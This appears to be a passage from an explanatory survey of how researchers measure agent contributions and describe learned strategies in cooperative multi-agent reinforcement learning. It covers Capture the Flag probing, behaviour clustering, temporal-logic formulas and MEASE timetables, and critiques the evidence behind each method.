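If the question is only who contributes, researchers don't need to look inside the network. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, copy the simulator at every step, make one agent do nothing in the copy and compare the team's rewards. Over T steps, the importance of agent i is

(1/T) Σₜ (rₜ − rₜ⁻ⁱ)

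where rₜ is the team's reward at step t and rₜ⁻ⁱ is the reward when agent i does nothing at that step.

One of their test games is Level-Based Foraging, in which agents can collect food only if their levels add up to at least the level of the food. As an invented example, suppose agents of levels 1, 2 and 3 try to collect a piece of food together, and the team earns as many points as the food's level:

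| Agent removed | Levels that remain | Points lost, level-5 food | Points lost, level-3 food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 0 |

If the team collects only the level-5 food in 50 steps, the level-2 and level-3 agents each have an importance of 5/50 = 0.1, and the level-1 agent has an importance of 0. For the level-3 food, every agent has an importance of 0, even though the team earned 3 points, because any two of them could have collected it without the third.

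The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. For the level-3 food, it gives the agents 0.5, 0.5 and 2 points, which add up to the 3 points earned. But the number of possible teams doubles with each additional agent, and with 20 agents, Mahjoub and colleagues needed about two hours to calculate the values for a single step.

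The measure takes less computation than the Shapley value and correlated strongly with it in foraging and in a warehouse game. It also ranked agents with fixed levels 1, 2 and 3 in the expected order. In one foraging comparison, which used a single seed, agents that shared a network contributed more evenly than agents with separate networks, where a few agents dominated.

Measuring an agent's importance by removing it for one step misses work that leads to reward later. In Overcooked, the reward arrives when a cook delivers the soup. Making the other cook pause at that moment changes nothing, so its measured importance is zero no matter how many onions it has loaded. The cleaners in Clean Up would also score zero. Measuring an agent's contribution in these games requires making it do nothing for the whole episode, and even then it may get in a teammate's way.

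### Tracking each agent's updates

A related paper tracks how agents change during training. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, measure how unpredictable each agent's choices are (its policy entropy) and how far each update moves its policy:

D = Σₐ π(a) ln [ π(a) / π_old(a) ]

If an agent used to choose two actions equally often and now chooses one of them 80% of the time, D is about 0.19. If the policy hasn't changed, D is zero. A low value can mean that an agent has found a good policy or is stuck with a bad one, so researchers need to read it alongside the reward. In one foraging run, the weaker algorithm's policies seemed to settle too early and then change little for over a million steps.

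Khlifi and colleagues also measure how often agents use each action, but their formula exaggerates the differences. It applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each count and then converts the results into shares. If an agent used one action 50 times and another 40 times, the first would score about 22,000 times as high as the second. Plain percentages would be easier to interpret.

In the warehouse game, the successful agents often chose action 0, while the Q-learning agents, which hardly learned the task, did not. In the foraging game, action 0 means doing nothing. If it means the same in the warehouse game, the successful agents spent much of their time waiting, so frequent waiting doesn't by itself show that an agent is lazy.

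## Capture the Flag and other attempts to describe strategies automatically

Counts of waits or hand-offs, like the object counts in hide-and-seek, cover only behaviour that a researcher thought of in advance. Several research teams have therefore written programs that group recordings of agents, or turn them into short descriptions, without being given a list of behaviours to look for.

DeepMind tried to describe strategies automatically in agents that play Capture the Flag. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained the agents in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena for *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019). Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, on a map that changes from game to game. Players can tag an opponent, who drops any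 flag they are carrying and returns to base. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 steps, and the agents see only the pixels on their screen.

Thirty agents learned together over about 450,000 games. Each had its own internal reward, which weighted 13 events such as picking up a flag. A second process regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, so the weights evolved towards values that won games. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

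### Reading game facts from a network

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each of the 200 resulting facts, they trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from the agent's network activity. If the classifier was accurate on new episodes, they said the agent had knowledge of the fact.

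The classifiers scored 91% on whether both flags were lying away from their bases, meaning that they would rank a random moment when this was true above a random moment when it was false 91% of the time. Chance is 50%, and the score for an agent trained by ordinary self-play was 70%. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and teammates.

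The study also applied the classifiers to an untrained network with random weights. This is a useful baseline because the screen displays the status of the flags, and even a random network passes on some of its input. Classifying facts about the past is better evidence of learned memory, since the current screen may no longer show them. Predictions about the future need more caution because an agent running down the corridor to the opponents' base will probably arrive soon, and a classifier can predict this from the agent's position even if the agent has not planned anything.

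Some facts about the game matched the activity of a single unit in the network. For example, one unit was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. The researchers called a unit "distinctly selective" if a yes-or-no threshold on its activity correctly indicated whether a fact was true in more than 97% of steps. This standard is demanding for common events but not for rare ones, because if something happens in 2% of steps, always answering "no" is right 98% of the time.

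### Why a decodable fact may go unused

Suppose one number in a network is 1 when the teammate has the flag and 0 otherwise, but the part that chooses actions gives it a weight of zero. A classifier could use that number to tell perfectly whether the teammate has the flag, but changing the number would not change the agent's actions. Lowe's agents had a similar gap between signalling and listening, except that here both happen inside one network.

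The network may also encode this information because of an extra training task. Jaderberg and colleagues write that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training", but the training included two extra tasks, one of which was to predict rewards from short sequences of observations. Agents earn points for picking up and capturing flags, so a network could learn to recognise these events for the prediction task even if the policy did not use them.

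The researchers also measured how sensitive the agent's outputs were to small changes in each pixel. Its estimate of future reward was sensitive to flags, other players and the on-screen information. This is closer to evidence that the agent uses what it represents, but it concerns pixels rather than facts such as whether a teammate has the flag. A more direct test, similar to the concept interventions in the cooking games, would hold the teammate-has-flag unit at its "no" level while the teammate is carrying the flag and check whether the agent behaves differently.

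### Thirty-two kinds of behaviour

To find recurring behaviours, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second clips and described every step of each clip with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible or which kind of room the agent was in. They trained one network to compress each clip into 128 numbers and a second to reconstruct the clip from those numbers. A clustering method then sorted the compressed clips into 32 groups.

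The researchers watched the results and named some of the groups. In "opponent base camping", an agent waits in the other team's base for the flag to reappear. Other groups were "home base defence", "teammate following" and "respawning", in which a tagged player is waiting to return and cannot move. A group can therefore represent a state of the game rather than something the agent has learned to do.

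The frequency of these behaviours changed during training. Camping appeared early, and only in agents whose networks worked at both a fast and a slow timescale. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while home base defence became more common again towards the end. The agents' mix of behaviours was most similar to that of human players after 200,000 games, around the time their rating overtook that of strong humans. After that, the agents continued to improve, but their behaviour became less similar to that of humans.

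In a summary of *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) explain that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. Improved opponents can't explain the decline, because the agents in the recordings always played against the same scripted bots. But the study measured how long a behaviour lasted per game, which also depends on how much opportunity agents had for it. Suppose a teammate carries the flag for 60 seconds per game midway through training and the agent follows for 30 of them. If the teammate later needs only 20 seconds and the agent follows for 10, following has dropped by two-thirds, although the agent still follows half the time. Dividing the time spent following by the time a teammate spends carrying the flag would remove this effect.

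The late rise in home defence coincided with a doubling of the internal penalty for letting opponents capture a flag. The larger penalty may have caused the rise, and researchers could test this by continuing training with the penalty fixed at its earlier value.

Two professional games testers described the agents' behaviour in a different way. They played repeatedly on one fixed map, drew the routes the agents preferred and planned captures that avoided them. After six hours, they could consistently beat the agents on that map. Their description predicted the agents' movements well enough to exploit them, a test that was never applied to the 32 groups. It did not carry over to new maps, where the testers won only 25% of games. The 56 features would not have captured these routes, since they record the type of room but not the path through it.

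### Recognising the pursuers from the evader's path

A program can also sort recordings accurately without identifying different strategies. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022), Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues tested one frozen evader against five teams of three pursuers. One team had trained with the evader, and the others were mixtures of hand-written Chasers and Interceptors. The researchers made a heat map of the evader's position in each of 5,000 episodes and trained ten kinds of classifier to identify the pursuer team from the map. The classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate.

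The evader circled the arena at a radius of 0.75 to 0.85 against the team it had trained with, and 0.5 to 0.55 against the hand-written teams. Sharma and colleagues conclude that its policy contained several strategies, some of which it never showed against its original pursuers. However, a single rule, such as moving away from the nearest pursuer, could also produce circles of different sizes against different teams. Researchers could test this by fitting a simple rule to the evader's actions against one team and measuring how well the rule predicts its actions against the others.

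The size of the squares in the heat maps also affected the result. With a 5 × 5 grid, episodes against the trained team formed a clearly separate group in a plot of the data. With a 20 × 20 or 100 × 100 grid, that group merged with one of the others. Someone who started with a fine grid might have concluded that the evader behaved similarly against both teams.

### Grouping whole teams by hidden variables

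Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, developed a method that needs no list of game events. It uses only the recorded states and actions, and summarises each trajectory with hidden variables, which are short lists of numbers that a network learns to assign. One list, w, describes the whole team, and another, zⁱ, describes agent i. Training maximises

J = E[ Σ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s, zⁱ) ] − β { E[ Σ D( q(zⁱ | τ) ‖ p(zⁱ | w) ) ] + D( q(w | τ) ‖ p(w) ) }

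averaged over the recorded trajectories τ. The first term is high if a reconstructed policy πⁱ can predict agent i's action a from the state s and that agent's list. D is the measure of difference between probability distributions that Khlifi and colleagues used to track policy updates. Its first appearance penalises individual lists (q) that differ from what the team's list would predict (p), which ties the two levels together. The second keeps the team lists from spreading out arbitrarily, and β sets the strength of both penalties. Trajectories with similar lists form a group.

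In one test, two agents moved around an area with two circles, A and B. Both earned a reward if they were both in A or if one was in each circle, but not if they were both in B. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained 50 pairs from scratch and pooled 20,000 trajectories. Each agent had learned two behaviours, going to A and going to B, which could combine in four ways. The method found three main groups at the team level, which were the three rewarded combinations.

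It could also show which agent was responsible for a change. In one training run, the team kept switching between two groups. The individual lists showed that one agent had settled on a circle while the other kept changing its choice. A return curve would not show this, because the two combinations give the same return.

In a game where three agents climb hills, adding a second level of individual lists to the team list reduced the error in predicting actions from 6.9 to 1.3. The individual lists also showed what each agent was doing. But they barely improved the grouping of teams, as the trajectories within each team-level group were about equally similar with both methods (average distances of 0.17 and 0.18).

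The researchers then applied the method to hide-and-seek, using four sets of trained agents released by OpenAI. OpenAI had labelled the sets running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, and ramp defence. The researchers recorded 100 games with each set, mixed the recordings and withheld the labels. The groups the method produced matched the labels well. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, perhaps because fort building and ramp defence both make it hard for the seekers to reach the hiders.

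This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each label was assigned to a set of networks rather than to what happened in a particular game. Networks from different points in training may also differ in speed or in how smoothly they turn, and a method that picked up on these differences would match the labels without detecting a fort or a ramp. Adding agents from a second training run would help test for this, because a method that detects strategies should group fort builders from both runs together.

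### A strategy as a logical formula

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, describe groups of StarCraft II battles in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They recorded 1,000 battles with each of three players: a learned agent, a hand-written expert and a player that acted at random. The main aim was to destroy the enemy's command centre. After grouping the battles, they searched each group for formulas that fitted the agent's play much better than the random player's.

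One formula for the expert has this form:

F( undefended AND X( G[0, 60]( ground units target the command centre ) ) )

F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and G means "throughout", here over an interval of 60 steps. In plain words: at some point the command centre has no defenders, and from the next step the ground units keep targeting it for about 60 steps. (A softer version of G allows exceptions, so that an action can count if it occurs in, say, 90% of the steps.)

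The formula was true of 78% of the expert's battles in one group and 1% of the random player's. If these shares are p and q, the score is the same measure D, here for a yes-or-no outcome,

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

which is about 3.1 here. The condition alone scores only 0.65. At some point the command centre was undefended in all of the expert's battles in this group, but also in about half of the random player's. The comparison therefore filters out facts about the scenario that would be true whoever was playing.

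"At some point" is much weaker than "whenever". A battle satisfies the formula if the ground units attack an undefended command centre once, even if they ignored several earlier opportunities. The search can also pair an action that lasts for most of a battle with almost any condition. In another group, the expert's ground units did nothing for 200 steps, and the search linked this to three conditions: no Starport (a building that provides aircraft when captured), no defenders at a Starport, and a defended command centre. Researchers would have to add or remove a Starport and see whether a learned agent's units start to move to find out which condition matters to the agent.

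The random player is also an easy baseline to beat, because it chooses a new action at every step and so almost never does the same thing for long. An agent stuck on one action because of a coding default would score highly for the same reason as one steadily carrying out a plan.

The expert is a good check because its six decision rules are known, as the hand-written predator rules were. The formulas recovered several of the expert's rules, including a plan to attack with aircraft while the ground units stay put. But the researchers had used those rules to help choose their 51 features, so the features already suited the expert.

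That matters more for the learned agent, which destroyed the command centre in only 13% of battles, compared with 52% for the expert. Its units often wandered around the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that this was indecision rather than a learned behaviour, because otherwise the search would have found a formula for it. However, none of the features recorded where on the map the units were, so the search could easily have missed a deliberate habit of staying in the middle.

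### Running the explanation in place of the policy

An explanation detailed enough to act on can be tested by following it. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extracts instructions for what to do and when from 1,000 recorded episodes per task. A memory network stores the episodes as patterns and averages the actions within short intervals. The method then keeps only actions that at least two agents perform in an interval and merges consecutive repeats.

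For a StarCraft battle with four tanks, the result was a short timetable:

| Steps | Instruction | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Away from enemies |
| 4–6 | Move south and north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Away from enemies |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Focus fire |

Wai and colleagues had agents follow the timetable in ten sets of 1,000 battles. The agents won 93.2% of the battles, compared with 93.7% for the original policy, so the timetable retained about 99.5% of the original win rate. The abstract describes the result as 93% of the original performance, but 93% is the timetable's win rate.

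They also changed parts of the timetable. The win rate fell to 88.1% when they replaced "south and north" with "west and north" at step 4, to 69.9% when they made a change at step 8, and to 19.8% when they removed the spreading movements. So the timetable is enough to win this battle, and spreading out is a necessary part of it.

Wai and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations "faithfully represent the coordination mechanisms" of the original policy. This doesn't follow from the win rate, because the timetable depends only on the time, whereas the original policy received observations and may have responded to them. The paper lists this scenario's randomness as low, so the policy could instead have memorised a sequence, as the blind StarCraft agents did.

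Moving an enemy or delaying its arrival would distinguish the two possibilities. If the original policy adjusted and still won while the timetable failed, the policy must use information that the timetable leaves out. A simpler check would be to count how often the policy and the timetable choose the same action in the same situation. The order of attack also needs a test, since the researchers call it "prioritized" but changed only the movements. If any other order won just as often, the order would be a habit with no effect on winning, like the direction in which the microscopic swimmers turned their rod.

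Requiring two agents to perform the same action also removes some kinds of teamwork from the explanation. In a two-agent team, it would delete any interval in which one agent held a door while the other went through. Lowering the threshold to one agent would keep such intervals but make the explanation longer.

In a user study, 31 people watched ten StarCraft episodes, first without explanations and then with them. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the explanations were fairly easy to follow. But the ratings are poor evidence that the explanations were correct, because participants rated their accuracy without seeing how the policy made its decisions. In the Diplomacy study, the explanations that experts found most helpful predicted little. Asking viewers to predict the tanks' next move, with and without the explanation,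 would have been more informative.

### How much do people still decide?

All four methods reduce the amount of watching, but people still make choices that can affect what they find:

| Method | Choices made by researchers | Source of the names | Policies studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 56 features, 32 groups | Researchers, after watching clips | Agents at several points in training, and other designs |
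| Omidshafiei and colleagues | How to represent states, and how to draw groups | Researchers, or OpenAI's labels | 50 training runs in each of two simple games; four released sets in hide-and-seek |
| Sequeira and colleagues | 51 features, two formula templates | Written into the features | One learned agent and one expert |
| Wai and colleagues | Length of intervals, at least two agents per action | Game commands, then interpreted by researchers | Frozen policies in four scenarios |

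Choosing the number of groups by a formula does not remove the problem. Sequeira and colleagues tried two to ten groups and kept the number that scored best for separation, which was four for both the expert and the learned agent. They suggest that this number can indicate how many different strategies an agent uses. But one of the learned agent's groups contained only 2 of its 900 battles, and they declined to interpret it. Repeating the Capture the Flag analysis with 16 and 64 groups would be a useful check on whether teammate following still peaks midway through training.

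The name of a feature can imply a purpose that isn't in the data. In the StarCraft features, a force is "advancing" on a target if it moves within about 66 degrees of the target's direction, so units walking past the target can qualify. By this definition, the random player was advancing on the command centre 14% of the time. Similarly, an agent that stays in its base because it is bad at finding its way out could be counted as defending it.

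*Beyond Rewards* has the best evidence on stability across training runs, at least in its simple games. With its 50 runs, researchers can see which behaviours recur and which appear only once. They could go further by learning the groups from 25 runs and testing whether they also fit the other 25. The ten sets of battles in *MEASE* don't show whether behaviour is stable across training runs, because they repeat the test of one timetable, not the training that produced the original policy.

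A larger search makes it harder to decide what counts as one behaviour. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (University of Maryland), Terry (2023) used reinforcement learning to look for as many "mature", or good, behaviours as possible in 12 simulated systems. Terry reports more than a hundred, most of them previously unknown to the people who had built the systems. Requiring a behaviour to be good excludes half-learned play, but it doesn't determine whether two similar successes are the same behaviour.

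The 12 systems include four versions of Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball. The versions differ in the number of pistons, the type of control or the learning algorithm, so the same way of moving the ball could appear in several of them. The thesis lists which training settings produced which behaviours for most of the systems, so another researcher can repeat the training from new seeds and check which of the hundred behaviours reappear.
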